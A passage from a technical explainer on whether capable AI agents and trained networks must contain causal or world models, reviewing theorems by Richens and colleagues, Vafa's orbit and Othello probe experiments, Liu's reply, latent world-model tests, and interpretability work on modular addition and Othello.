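Real agents aren't optimal, so suppose the program's expected cost may be up to £9 above the lowest possible. If the light causes the fault, the program may switch anywhere between q = 40% and q = 60%. If the light doesn't cause the fault, the program may switch at any q from 72% upwards, or never. These ranges do not overlap, so the engineer can still tell the two cases apart. Once the allowance exceeds about £13, the ranges overlap and some switching points fit both cases.

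Similarly, in the general theorem for imperfect agents, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, δ, when δ is small. The recovered graph may miss weak causal links but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes–no variables. With a regret bound equal to 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, it found the right causal structure in about 90% of the environments, whereas guessing the direction would be right half the time. This is encouraging evidence that the method tolerates regret, although two variables are the fewest that can have any causal structure.

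### How much the theorem assumes

The required number of changes is much harder to meet than the required level of regret. A local change to a yes–no variable can leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or flip it. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, before counting mixtures. The tests on pixelated and low-contrast pictures in the previous section covered only a handful of changes. A classifier that passes a few tests like those may owe its success to a bias that happens to suit them, and Richens and Everitt accept that such biases may be enough for many real tasks. They expect robustness to a smaller set of changes to require some causal knowledge, but they did not prove this.

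The theorem does not cover some kinds of change, such as the appearance of a new variable or a biased selection of cases. A hospital may face such a change if it buys a new type of scanner or starts to receive only patients whom other hospitals have turned away.

The premise partly contains the conclusion, because an agent that decides correctly after every intervention must know something about interventions. The theorem adds that correct choices about one decision are enough to determine the causal relations among all the variables behind it, including the hidden ones.

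The theorem implies that a program satisfying the bound in the warning-light example would have to encode whether the light causes the fault. Without further assumptions, no learning method can determine this from inspection records alone. Examples from the changed setting can help, even unlabelled ones. For example, if engineers cure the faults at one site and most of the lights there go out, the fault was causing the light.

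Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who judges patients' risk from their symptoms and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. The treatment has cured some diseases and caused side effects, so the old links between symptoms and risk no longer hold. To judge risk well from the first day, across a wide enough range of such moves, a doctor or a medical AI would need a good approximate model of how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The theorem concerns adaptation without retraining, so it doesn't cover a doctor who can first spend a month learning from outcomes on the new ward.

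### Goals that take many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that act repeatedly in an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A repair usually breaks the assumption that the rules stay fixed, because the technician's action changes the machine.

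A goal in this setting is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the length of the longest list. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either fix a machine through a set sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each step is to work. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

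Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities together make up a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's behaviour determines an estimate of each P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose that resetting a controller works 80% of the time and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most 19 percentage points for goals of depth 11 and 6 points for goals of depth 101. If δ is 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but the error is still below 6 points for goals of depth 1,001. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs an accurate model for long goals.

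The proof again relies on the point at which the agent switches its choice. The agent chooses between two goals, each involving 20 resets. The first is met if at most r resets work, and the second if more than r do. As r increases, the first goal becomes easier and the second harder, so an optimal agent switches from the second to the first when r reaches the median number of successes. If that happens at r = 14, the success rate of a reset must be between about 67% and 72%. The proof uses only a small family of goals like these, so the agent does not have to be good at everything.

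Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal depth the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the extraction to work in practice, though the test environment was tiny compared with a hospital or a codebase.

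A log of other people's repairs would not always be enough to learn such a model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a multi-step environment that produces the same recorded behaviour as another environment, but where setting the actions has different effects. This can happen when technicians choose their actions for reasons the log omits.

### The exception for a single step

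The error bound divides by zero for goals of depth 1, so it is useless there. Richens and colleagues proved that no better bound exists for an agent concerned only with the next state. Such an agent can be optimal while its behaviour puts no limits on any individual transition probability, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. If it prefers a reset to a restart, the success rates could be 90% and 10%, or 51% and 50%.

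Naming a fault is a one-step task of this kind. A classifier in a stable clinic or factory has to pick the most likely label, and neither theorem implies that it needs a model of the patient or the machine to do so. It would need one if it had to stay accurate under a large set of interventions, because the 2024 theorem also applies to single decisions.

Repairs that take many steps are harder to do without a model, but length alone doesn't make one necessary. A program that has memorised one twenty-step procedure can carry it out without knowing what would happen if it left out step nine. The theorem applies to agents that succeed at many different multi-step goals, including ones that combine the same steps in new ways. Finding a way to restart a production line when two of the usual parts are out of stock probably requires that ability, while replacing a standard part from a checklist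 doesn't.

Even then, the required model may be inaccurate about rare but serious outcomes. Suppose a reset starts a fire once in 1,000 attempts. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the bound allows an error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the agent's behaviour is consistent with a fire rate anywhere from zero to nearly six times the true rate. Success depends mostly on common outcomes, so an agent can achieve most of its goals while ignoring rare outcomes.

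The model may also leave out causal relations within a single moment. Suppose the light and the fault always appear in the same time step. An agent that knows how likely each action is to produce the pair can plan well without knowing which of the two causes the other. That is enough if only its goals change, but if somebody rewires the lamp, the agent will need to know which causes which. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

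### Whether the agent uses the model

All these proofs extract the model from the agent's decisions, which shows that the decisions contain enough information to reconstruct it but not that the agent consults anything like it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes only that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan or, in any deeper sense, knows what it contains.

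Suppose the heating engineer's repair table had a correct row for every possible intervention on the boiler. By the 2024 theorem, someone could work out the causal model from that table, but an apprentice using it would still only be looking up rows. Such a table would be far too long to compile, and a trained network with limited capacity has to store its answers more compactly. A causal model is one compact way to store them, so it is a plausible guess that a very robust network contains one, though the theorems don't prove it. Queloz and Beckmann's condition for understanding is that sound internal structure should reliably control the output, and showing that a network meets it requires evidence from inside the network.

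These results still improve on the 1970 "good regulator theorem", which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Both papers point out that the 1970 proof would count a controller as having a model even if it took the same action in every state. The newer theorems link the model's accuracy to measured performance, so consistent behavior alone is not enough to count as having a model.

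Richens and Everitt also see a practical use. AlphaFold predicts protein structures accurately but, according to a study they cite, has not improved the understanding of how proteins fold. If such a system were robust enough, people could in principle extract from it the causal model they lack. Nobody has shown that AlphaFold meets the theorem's conditions, and querying a system about every intervention on a protein would take far more work than the two-variable test.

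### When nobody tells the agent what has changed

In both theorems the agent is told its goal or the change in its environment. A deployed agent often has to infer this from what has happened so far. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) asked what such an agent has to keep in memory. They also report that in 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 result to sequences of decisions in which actions affect the environment.

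Suppose two versions of a machine have identical control panels and show the same reading at some point in a repair, but one needs the valve opened and the other needs it closed. An agent can't determine the right action from that reading alone, so if it does well on both versions, its memory must already differ between them. Yamin and colleagues proved this for any form of memory and calculated how different the contents must be. For example, suppose the agent always reaches this point, a wrong action there reduces its total score by 9, and its average score on each version is at most 0.9 below the best possible. It then chooses wrongly at most a tenth of the time. If the two versions are equally common, someone who saw only the agent's memory at that point could identify the version at least 90% of the time.

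This shows that the memory separates the two machines, but not whether it represents how either one works. A single stored bit, "open" or "close", would be enough to separate them. Two versions that need the same actions throughout may leave identical traces in memory, just as the learner with three remedies could merge faults that had the same remedy. Yamin and colleagues need a stronger condition to recover the probabilities of what happens next. The memory must also contain enough information to estimate the values of extra "probe" goals, which test predictions about the next state. An agent trained only to finish repairs might not meet this condition.

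### Reusing mechanisms in a new setting

A causal model can also reduce the number of examples needed after a change. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) studies learners with plenty of data from one setting and little or none from another. In its simplest example, every variable is a digit from 0 to 9. In the first setting, the label is X₁ − X₂, keeping only the last digit and adding some random error. In the second, it is X₃ − X₂ with the same kind of error.

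No subset of the three inputs has the same statistical relation to the label in both settings, so a method that searches for stable correlations finds none to transfer. But the mechanism is subtraction in both. A learner with information about which inputs the mechanism uses in each setting can therefore learn subtraction from the first and apply it in the second without new examples.

A learner can also combine mechanisms. One way to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers is to keep replacing them with the smaller number and their difference until they are equal. Starting from 12 and 8, this gives 8 and 4, then 4 and 4, so the answer is 4. A learner that has picked up maximum, minimum and subtraction separately can chain them to compute the divisor, although no single mechanism in its training data computes it. In an experiment on this task, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method came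 close to the best achievable accuracy.

A learner that doesn't know the causal structure in advance has to try combinations and use the few new examples to choose among them. The number of examples that guarantees a good choice grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps in the shortest combination that works, so doubling the steps multiplies the number of examples by about eight. If the new setting depends on a mechanism that the old one lacked, the old data don't help with that part.

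The analysis assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the variables at once. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but much less safe for machines, where low voltage might cause both the light and the fault. The analysis also guarantees that reusable mechanisms are enough for fast adaptation, but not that they are necessary, because a learner may adapt quickly to one new setting by using a shortcut that happens to work there too.

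## Experiments in simulated worlds whose laws are known

It is easier to check whether a network has learned a mechanism when the mechanism is already known. Nobody can write down all the laws that govern a patient or a boiler, but a simulation runs on laws its builder wrote. Researchers can train a network on the simulation's output alone and then compare what it learned with those laws.

Planetary motion is a good test case because Kepler could forecast orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses, before Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to forecast orbits would also learn the law.

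### A network that forecasts orbits

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the design behind current language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million parameters. Transformers take in data in units called tokens, so the researchers converted positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. The data came to 20 billion tokens.

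The model's forecasts had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. The average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming each planet stayed where it was.

The researchers then turned to force. Newton's law gives the pull between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r as

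F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a small dataset, using the true forces at 1% of the recorded points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems and covered only the strength of the force. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the path alone can't reveal it. The researchers therefore included two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Masses are constant within a system, so only the distance varies there. They tested the network only at points that closely resembled those in the fine-tuning data.

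The researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it predict each force from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

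Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence supports only a weaker claim. All five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so the variety of formulas may show only that the predictions were bad. Still, it is striking that the predictions were so bad when a crude method succeeded easily once it had the state.

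### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail on a single quantity such as force for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues designed a test that uses many invented quantities. The test relies on inductive bias, because a learner with the right world model should prefer rules in which the answer depends only on the state. The simplest version is called an inductive bias probe.

1. Choose the world model to test for. This determines which inputs are in the same state.
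2. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and label a small set of inputs accordingly.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on that set and record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels. The experiments used 100 sets of 100 examples.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

The first score, for respecting state, is the probability that a copy gives two inputs in the same state the same answer. The second, for distinguishing state, is the probability that it gives two inputs in different states different answers. If m(x) is a copy's answer for input x, and φ(x) is the state that x leads to, then

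respecting = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

distinguishing = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 in a row. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both take it to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both take it to position 3. The table gives invented answers from four copies, one for each way of labelling the two positions.

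| Copy | Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Right | Right, right, left | Right, right | Right, stay, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answers agree in six of the eight comparisons between inputs in the same state, so the respecting score is 0.75. They differ in four of the sixteen comparisons between inputs in different states, so the distinguishing score is 0.25. A perfect learner would get 1 for respecting and 0.5 for distinguishing, because two random labels are the same half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that a perfect learner gets 1 for both, which gives this learner 0.5 for both.

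Neither score means much without the other. A network that always outputs 0 gets a perfect score for respecting state and zero for distinguishing it, and a network that outputs random values gets the reverse.

The states in the orbit experiment vary continuously, so the copies learned random linear combinations of the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The researchers compared the copies with a learner that had direct access to the state. The network's outputs were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better.

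### A row of positions and a board game

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to a counter on a row of up to five positions and to Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on an 8×8 board. They trained five network designs to predict the next move from the moves so far. The older RNN and LSTM read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory, and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2 also carry a memory forward.

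All five learned the rules of legal play. On the five-position row, each network's top-ranked move was always legal. For Othello, the detailed results show legal rates of 99.2% to 99.9%. The paper's main text gives the rate as "nearly 100%" in one place and about 90% in another, but the 90% appears to be a mistake.

The probe scores were much lower:

| Network | Row of five, respecting | Row of five, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
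|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The networks' scores fell as the number of positions in the row grew. Even a transformer trained on ten million tokens from a five-position row reflected the row's states poorly, which is surprising because there are only five.

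The networks tended to wrongly treat different Othello boards alike when the boards allowed exactly the same legal moves. The transformer's distinguishing score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All five designs had a gap of this kind, both in Othello and on the row, where the three middle positions allow the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves, which is enough for predicting moves.

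The networks had still learned something useful about the board. In three new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces, pretrained networks beat untrained ones of the same design in all fifteen comparisons. The transformer judged who had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy with pretraining and 75.4% without. Yet pretraining barely changed its respecting score in Othello and lowered its distinguishing score from 0.84 to 0.62.

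The paper also claims that networks with better probe scores do better on the new tasks. It combines the two scores into a ratio, respecting / (1 − distinguishing), and reports correlations with performance of 0.46 to 0.97, but omits their signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. One reason is that an untrained RNN, which answered almost at random, had a distinguishing score of 0.99 and therefore by far the highest ratio. The probe measures whether a network generalises by state, but these results don't show that its scores predict success on new tasks.

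### The test of language models

Unlike the orbit network, language models have been trained on text about physics, so Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. For each of five simulated solar systems, the models got 450 points on a planet's path and the strength of the force at ten of them. They had to fill in the force at the other 440. The prompt described the planet's orbit but called the forces only "outcomes".

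Most of the predictions were poor. Within one system the force is a constant divided by r², so one known value is enough to calculate the rest. The inverse-square law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, but the models mostly failed to connect it with an unlabelled column of numbers.

This was a small test, without fine-tuning or the full probe, and it can't show what later models do. It also combined the task of recognising that the numbers were forces with the task of calculating them. Naming the quantity in the prompt would have separated the two.

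### Why the orbit network missed the forces

*From Kepler to Newton*, by Ziming Liu and colleagues, traced the orbit network's failure to three design choices. One was the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, called its embedding, which starts out random. Neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as any other two, and the network has to learn from the data that they are adjacent.

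Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa's team had released and looked for a direction in the embeddings that matched the true coordinates. The best match had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distance to the sun, which it needs to calculate the force. They accept that the network might store positions in a more complicated form that this test would miss. That is quite likely, because the network's forecasts are accurate.

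They then trained small networks on sine waves to find out how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D. The results fitted

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. The data therefore has to grow somewhat faster than the number of bins to keep the map equally good.

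Using the coordinates directly, without bins, avoids this problem but lets small errors build up, because each forecast becomes part of the input for the next. In some forecasts the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a little random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the best noise level, networks without bins made better forecasts than networks with bins, whatever the size of the dataset. Without noise, they could do worse on large datasets, which may be why Vafa's team had found that bins worked better.

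Neither change was enough to produce Newton's account. The result depended on the context length, the number of past positions available to the network. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with only about 0.9. With two positions, they could read the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

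Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration due to the sun's pull. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where the pull at that distance is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it inwards by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. The first two terms need only simple arithmetic, so what remains for the network to learn is essentially the pull.

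The network with the long context made better forecasts. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out their errors, whereas a calculation from two positions is sensitive to an error in either. The network that fits ellipses is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know where the planet will be next month.

### Whether the reply refutes the original finding

The two papers agree that a standard transformer trained to forecast orbits does not learn Newton's law. After correcting the problems with the bins and the build-up of errors, Liu and colleagues still found that the model learned ellipses rather than forces when the context was long. Their results explain the original failure. They also show that transformers can learn forces from orbits. Vafa and colleagues had not denied this, and had suggested building in knowledge of the subject as a way to improve such models.

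The second team also did not repeat the first team's test. They read forces from the network's internal activity but did not fine-tune it on forces or run the inductive bias probe. A quantity can be readable from a network's activity even if the network makes little use of it. In a study of chess networks, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared three sets of moves over 15,000 games: those legal on the true board, those legal on a board read from the network's internal activity, and those the network itself treated as legal. The moves legal on the board read from the network matched the true legal moves more closely than the moves the network treated as legal did.

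The second simulation was also easier. In Liu's data, every sun exerted the same pull at a given distance, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa's data, the sun's mass varied tenfold. That mass affects how sharply the planet's path bends, and measuring a bend takes at least three positions. A network with a context of two therefore couldn't have computed the forces in the original task.

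The researchers chose a context of two because they knew the form of Newton's laws. Someone who trains a model on patient records doesn't know how much history the disease process depends on, and a context that is too short may leave out a cause. The result is good evidence that inductive bias determines which account a network learns, but it doesn't show how to find unknown mechanisms.

The difference between the two accounts should matter most after an intervention. If a collision changes a planet's speed, an ellipse fitted to its last 100 positions will be wrong because most of them come from the old orbit, whereas calculating the force from two positions after the collision would give the right result immediately. Liu and colleagues expect accounts based on forces to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and did not test it.

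### How far ahead a network has to predict

Both orbit studies trained networks to predict one step ahead. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, varied this distance, which they call the prediction horizon. (The context is how far back the input goes, and the horizon is how far ahead the target lies.)

In their simplest task there are S positions in a row. The network receives a position s and a move a, anywhere from A steps left to A steps right, and has to predict the position s + a. A is the horizon. Each position has an arbitrary code, so the input doesn't show which positions are neighbours. A network can solve the task by memorising every combination, or by discovering the order of the positions and adding a to s.

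With a small horizon A, the network's internal representations stayed disordered even though it could solve the task. With a large A, deep networks arranged the positions in order along a curve. The value of A at which this happened was proportional to the length of the row, S.

This may be because a longer horizon makes memorising more complicated relative to the rule, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. With 20 positions, there are 58 valid combinations to memorise if moves are at most one step and 310 if they are up to ten steps, but the rule "add the move to the position" stays the same length. The network's depth also mattered, because deeper networks are more biased towards solutions that use few independent directions.

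Ratzon and Barak could not prove the result for the straight row, but they derived a formula for a ring of positions. It estimates how many independent directions the best linear map from input to output uses:

S³ / [(2A + 1)(S² + 2AS + S − 4A² − 4A − 1)].

For a ring of 40 positions, this is about 12.5 when A is 1 and 1.7 when A is 9. With the longer horizon, a couple of directions carry most of the information, and in the ring these encode the input's position on the circle.

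The effect also appeared in less artificial tasks. In one, a network received a picture of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and had to generate a picture of the sum. The researchers left some combinations out of the training data. Networks trained with larger additions did better on these combinations on average, although the results varied widely between runs. However, in one type of network, the representations were simplest when A was about half of S and became more complicated beyond that, which the researchers did not explain.

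Training to predict further ahead helped these networks recover the state, in this case the position on the row. It might not have helped the orbit network find forces, because an ellipse predicts a planet's position any number of steps ahead. Training on longer forecasts would therefore not obviously lead a network to replace ellipses with gravity.

### Agents with a built-in world model

Unlike the networks described so far, some agents have a separate component for a world model. An encoder turns observations into an internal code for the state, and a second network predicts how that code will change after each action. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested whether three leading designs of this kind (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) predict correctly. The tasks were simple simulations, such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart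 and balancing it.

They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states must have different codes, and predicting the next code must give the same result as letting the world change and encoding what happens. If r(s) is the code for state s, f the true law, f̂ the learned one and a the action, the second condition is

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

To measure this, the researchers had each model predict its own codes many steps ahead for a known series of actions. They then compared the predictions with the codes the model produced from the actual observations. A faithful model would have an R² of 100% no matter how many steps ahead it predicted.

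Many of the successful agents had world models that were far from accurate. One version of TD-MPC2 received a single image at a time, together with the true speeds of the cart and pole. It earned a reward of 865 on the pole task, almost as much as the 878 earned by a version with the complete state. But its predictions 30 steps ahead, less than a second of simulated time, had an R² of 5%. This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues about general agents, because each of these agents had only one goal. An agent may also hold predictive information in other components, such as the network that chooses its actions, so a bad explicit world model doesn't prove that the agent has no other world model.

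Unlike the other models, LeWM learns to predict without any reward and then plans with its predictions. Given the complete state, its predictions 30 steps ahead had an R² of 99.9%, and it scored 757. Given images, its predictions still had an R² of 96.7% ten steps ahead, but it scored only 151 because the task needs longer plans. The paper's abstract says that none of the models solves the task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. That claim fits the versions trained on images better than the version of LeWM with the complete state, which comes very close to doing so.

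Speed was part of the difficulty with images, since a single picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Supplying the true speeds raised the R² of TD-MPC2's predictions ten steps ahead from 30% to 81%, but lowered DreamerV3's from 64% to 38%. The form of the input also mattered. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the complete state with an exactly reversible formula, so no information was lost, and gave the result to LeWM. LeWM could still do the task after one layer of scrambling, but not after two or three. The 7,000 bins may have caused a similar problem for the orbit network by making simple spatial relations hard to find.

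They also ran a control experiment that bears on the evidence from reading a network's internal activity. They planned with the true simulator and added errors only to its predictions of what happens next. The state remained perfectly readable, but the reward fell. A readable state therefore does not guarantee that a model correctly predicts how the state will change.

### From toy worlds to deployed models

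Vafa explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that such experiments are a test bed of problems with known answers, and that a model that does well on them deserves more trust on problems whose answers nobody knows. How much more depends on how closely the test problems resemble the unsolved ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider warn that success on their simple tasks doesn't mean a model will cope with harder ones, and they present the failures as counterexamples rather than as evidence about all world models.

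The orbit experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a model must have learned the mechanism if it predicts almost perfectly. But it doesn't show how often large deployed models lack the mechanism, or in which subjects.

There are reasons to expect some models to do better. A model trained on falling objects, tides and spacecraft as well as orbits would need many separate rules if it didn't learn the law of gravity, so the single law might be a shorter description of the data. Large language models can also write and run programs that apply a known law, although the three tested mostly failed to identify that the task required one.

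The harder problem is that the probe requires a complete list of which inputs represent the same state. Such a list is easy to make for Othello, but no hospital could write one for its patients. It could only check particular pairs, such as two differently worded records of the same patient.

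## What is found inside trained networks

Most of the experiments in simulated worlds compared a network's answers with the known laws. Researchers can also examine the calculation behind an answer, because they have access to every number in it. A network passes its input through layers of small units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. If the network contains a mechanism, it must be in how the activations depend on one another, but the activations are unlabeled.

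### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small predictor that takes a network's activations as input and outputs some quantity of interest. (The inductive bias probe in the previous section was a different test, which used only the network's answers.) To check whether a network that predicts Othello moves keeps track of the board, researchers can record its activations over many games and train a probe to name what is on each square. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

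ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the result into a label. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain enough information to work out the board.

Being able to read information from a network with a probe does not show that the network uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. In an experiment with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could identify a property well above chance even when it varied at random and so did not help with the network's task. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also cites a warning that a complicated probe can itself infer features that the network never uses.

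Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. They can set some activations to zero or to their average (ablation), overwrite them with activations from a different input (patching), or adjust them until a probe gives a different reading. This applies Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing to the network, since a probe only reads the activations and an intervention changes them. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews an experiment in which researchers removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. They found that removing some information that a probe could read accurately had little effect on the model's performance.

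Interventions can mislead too, because almost any network gets worse if someone damages enough of it. In a good experiment, researchers therefore predict a specific change in the output, or compare the damage with the effect of removing the same number of other neurons.

### Addition on a circle

The clearest case of a network learning real structure comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 past a full circuit, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 70 comes just before 71.

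The researchers worked out the network's method from its parameters. The network turns each number into an angle, so adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. The angle for a number a is wa, where w is k/113 of a full turn and k is a whole number. With k = 14, w is 44.6°. Without the complete turns, 70 maps to 242.1° and 60 to 156.1°.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle. These are −0.468 and −0.884 for 70, and −0.914 and 0.405 for 60. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

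cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The results are 0.79 and 0.62, the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is the angle for 17. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c = 17.

With only one value of k, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as the 1 scored by the correct answer, 17, because eight steps of 44.6° nearly complete a turn. The network also does the calculation with k = 35, 41, 42 and 52 and adds up the scores. If all five values count equally, 17 gets 5 and 25 gets only about 1.4.

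Ablations confirmed this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions clearly worse, and removing all five reduced accuracy to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved the predictions. The researchers also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with the values given by their formulas, and accuracy did not change.

The network first memorised the training pairs and got most others wrong. It became accurate on new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the predictions depended on the five frequencies and found that the circular method had begun to form at about pass 1,400. From about pass 9,400, the network lost its memorised answers and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. For thousands of passes before that, a test on held-out pairs would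 not have shown that the general method was forming.

The switch depended on inductive bias. Training penalised large parameters, and the circular method needs smaller parameters than a memorised table does. Without that penalty or something similar, the networks never switched.

Other networks have learned related solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to add pictures of numbers using the same identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums. These networks are small and perform a single task, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual analysis to understand one.

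### A board that can be edited

Othello is a harder test because each move can flip several of the opponent's pieces, so the board depends on the whole history of the game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input was a list of moves, with one symbol for each square, and contained no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours. The network's top choice on new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

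They then used probes to read the board state from the network's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while a probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best point in the network. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong, compared with 47% for always answering "empty". This comparison matters because it shows that a probe can extract quite a lot even from a network that has learned nothing.

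In the more important experiment, Li and colleagues edited the network's activations to turn a white piece black. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square as black, then let the network finish its calculation. The next layer tended to restore the original colour, so they repeated the edit in each later layer. They compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its predictions from before the edit were scored against the same edited board.

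They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the average was 0.06 mistakes, compared with 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network works out legal moves from a board, because it could not have memorised the answers for positions that never appeared in its training games.

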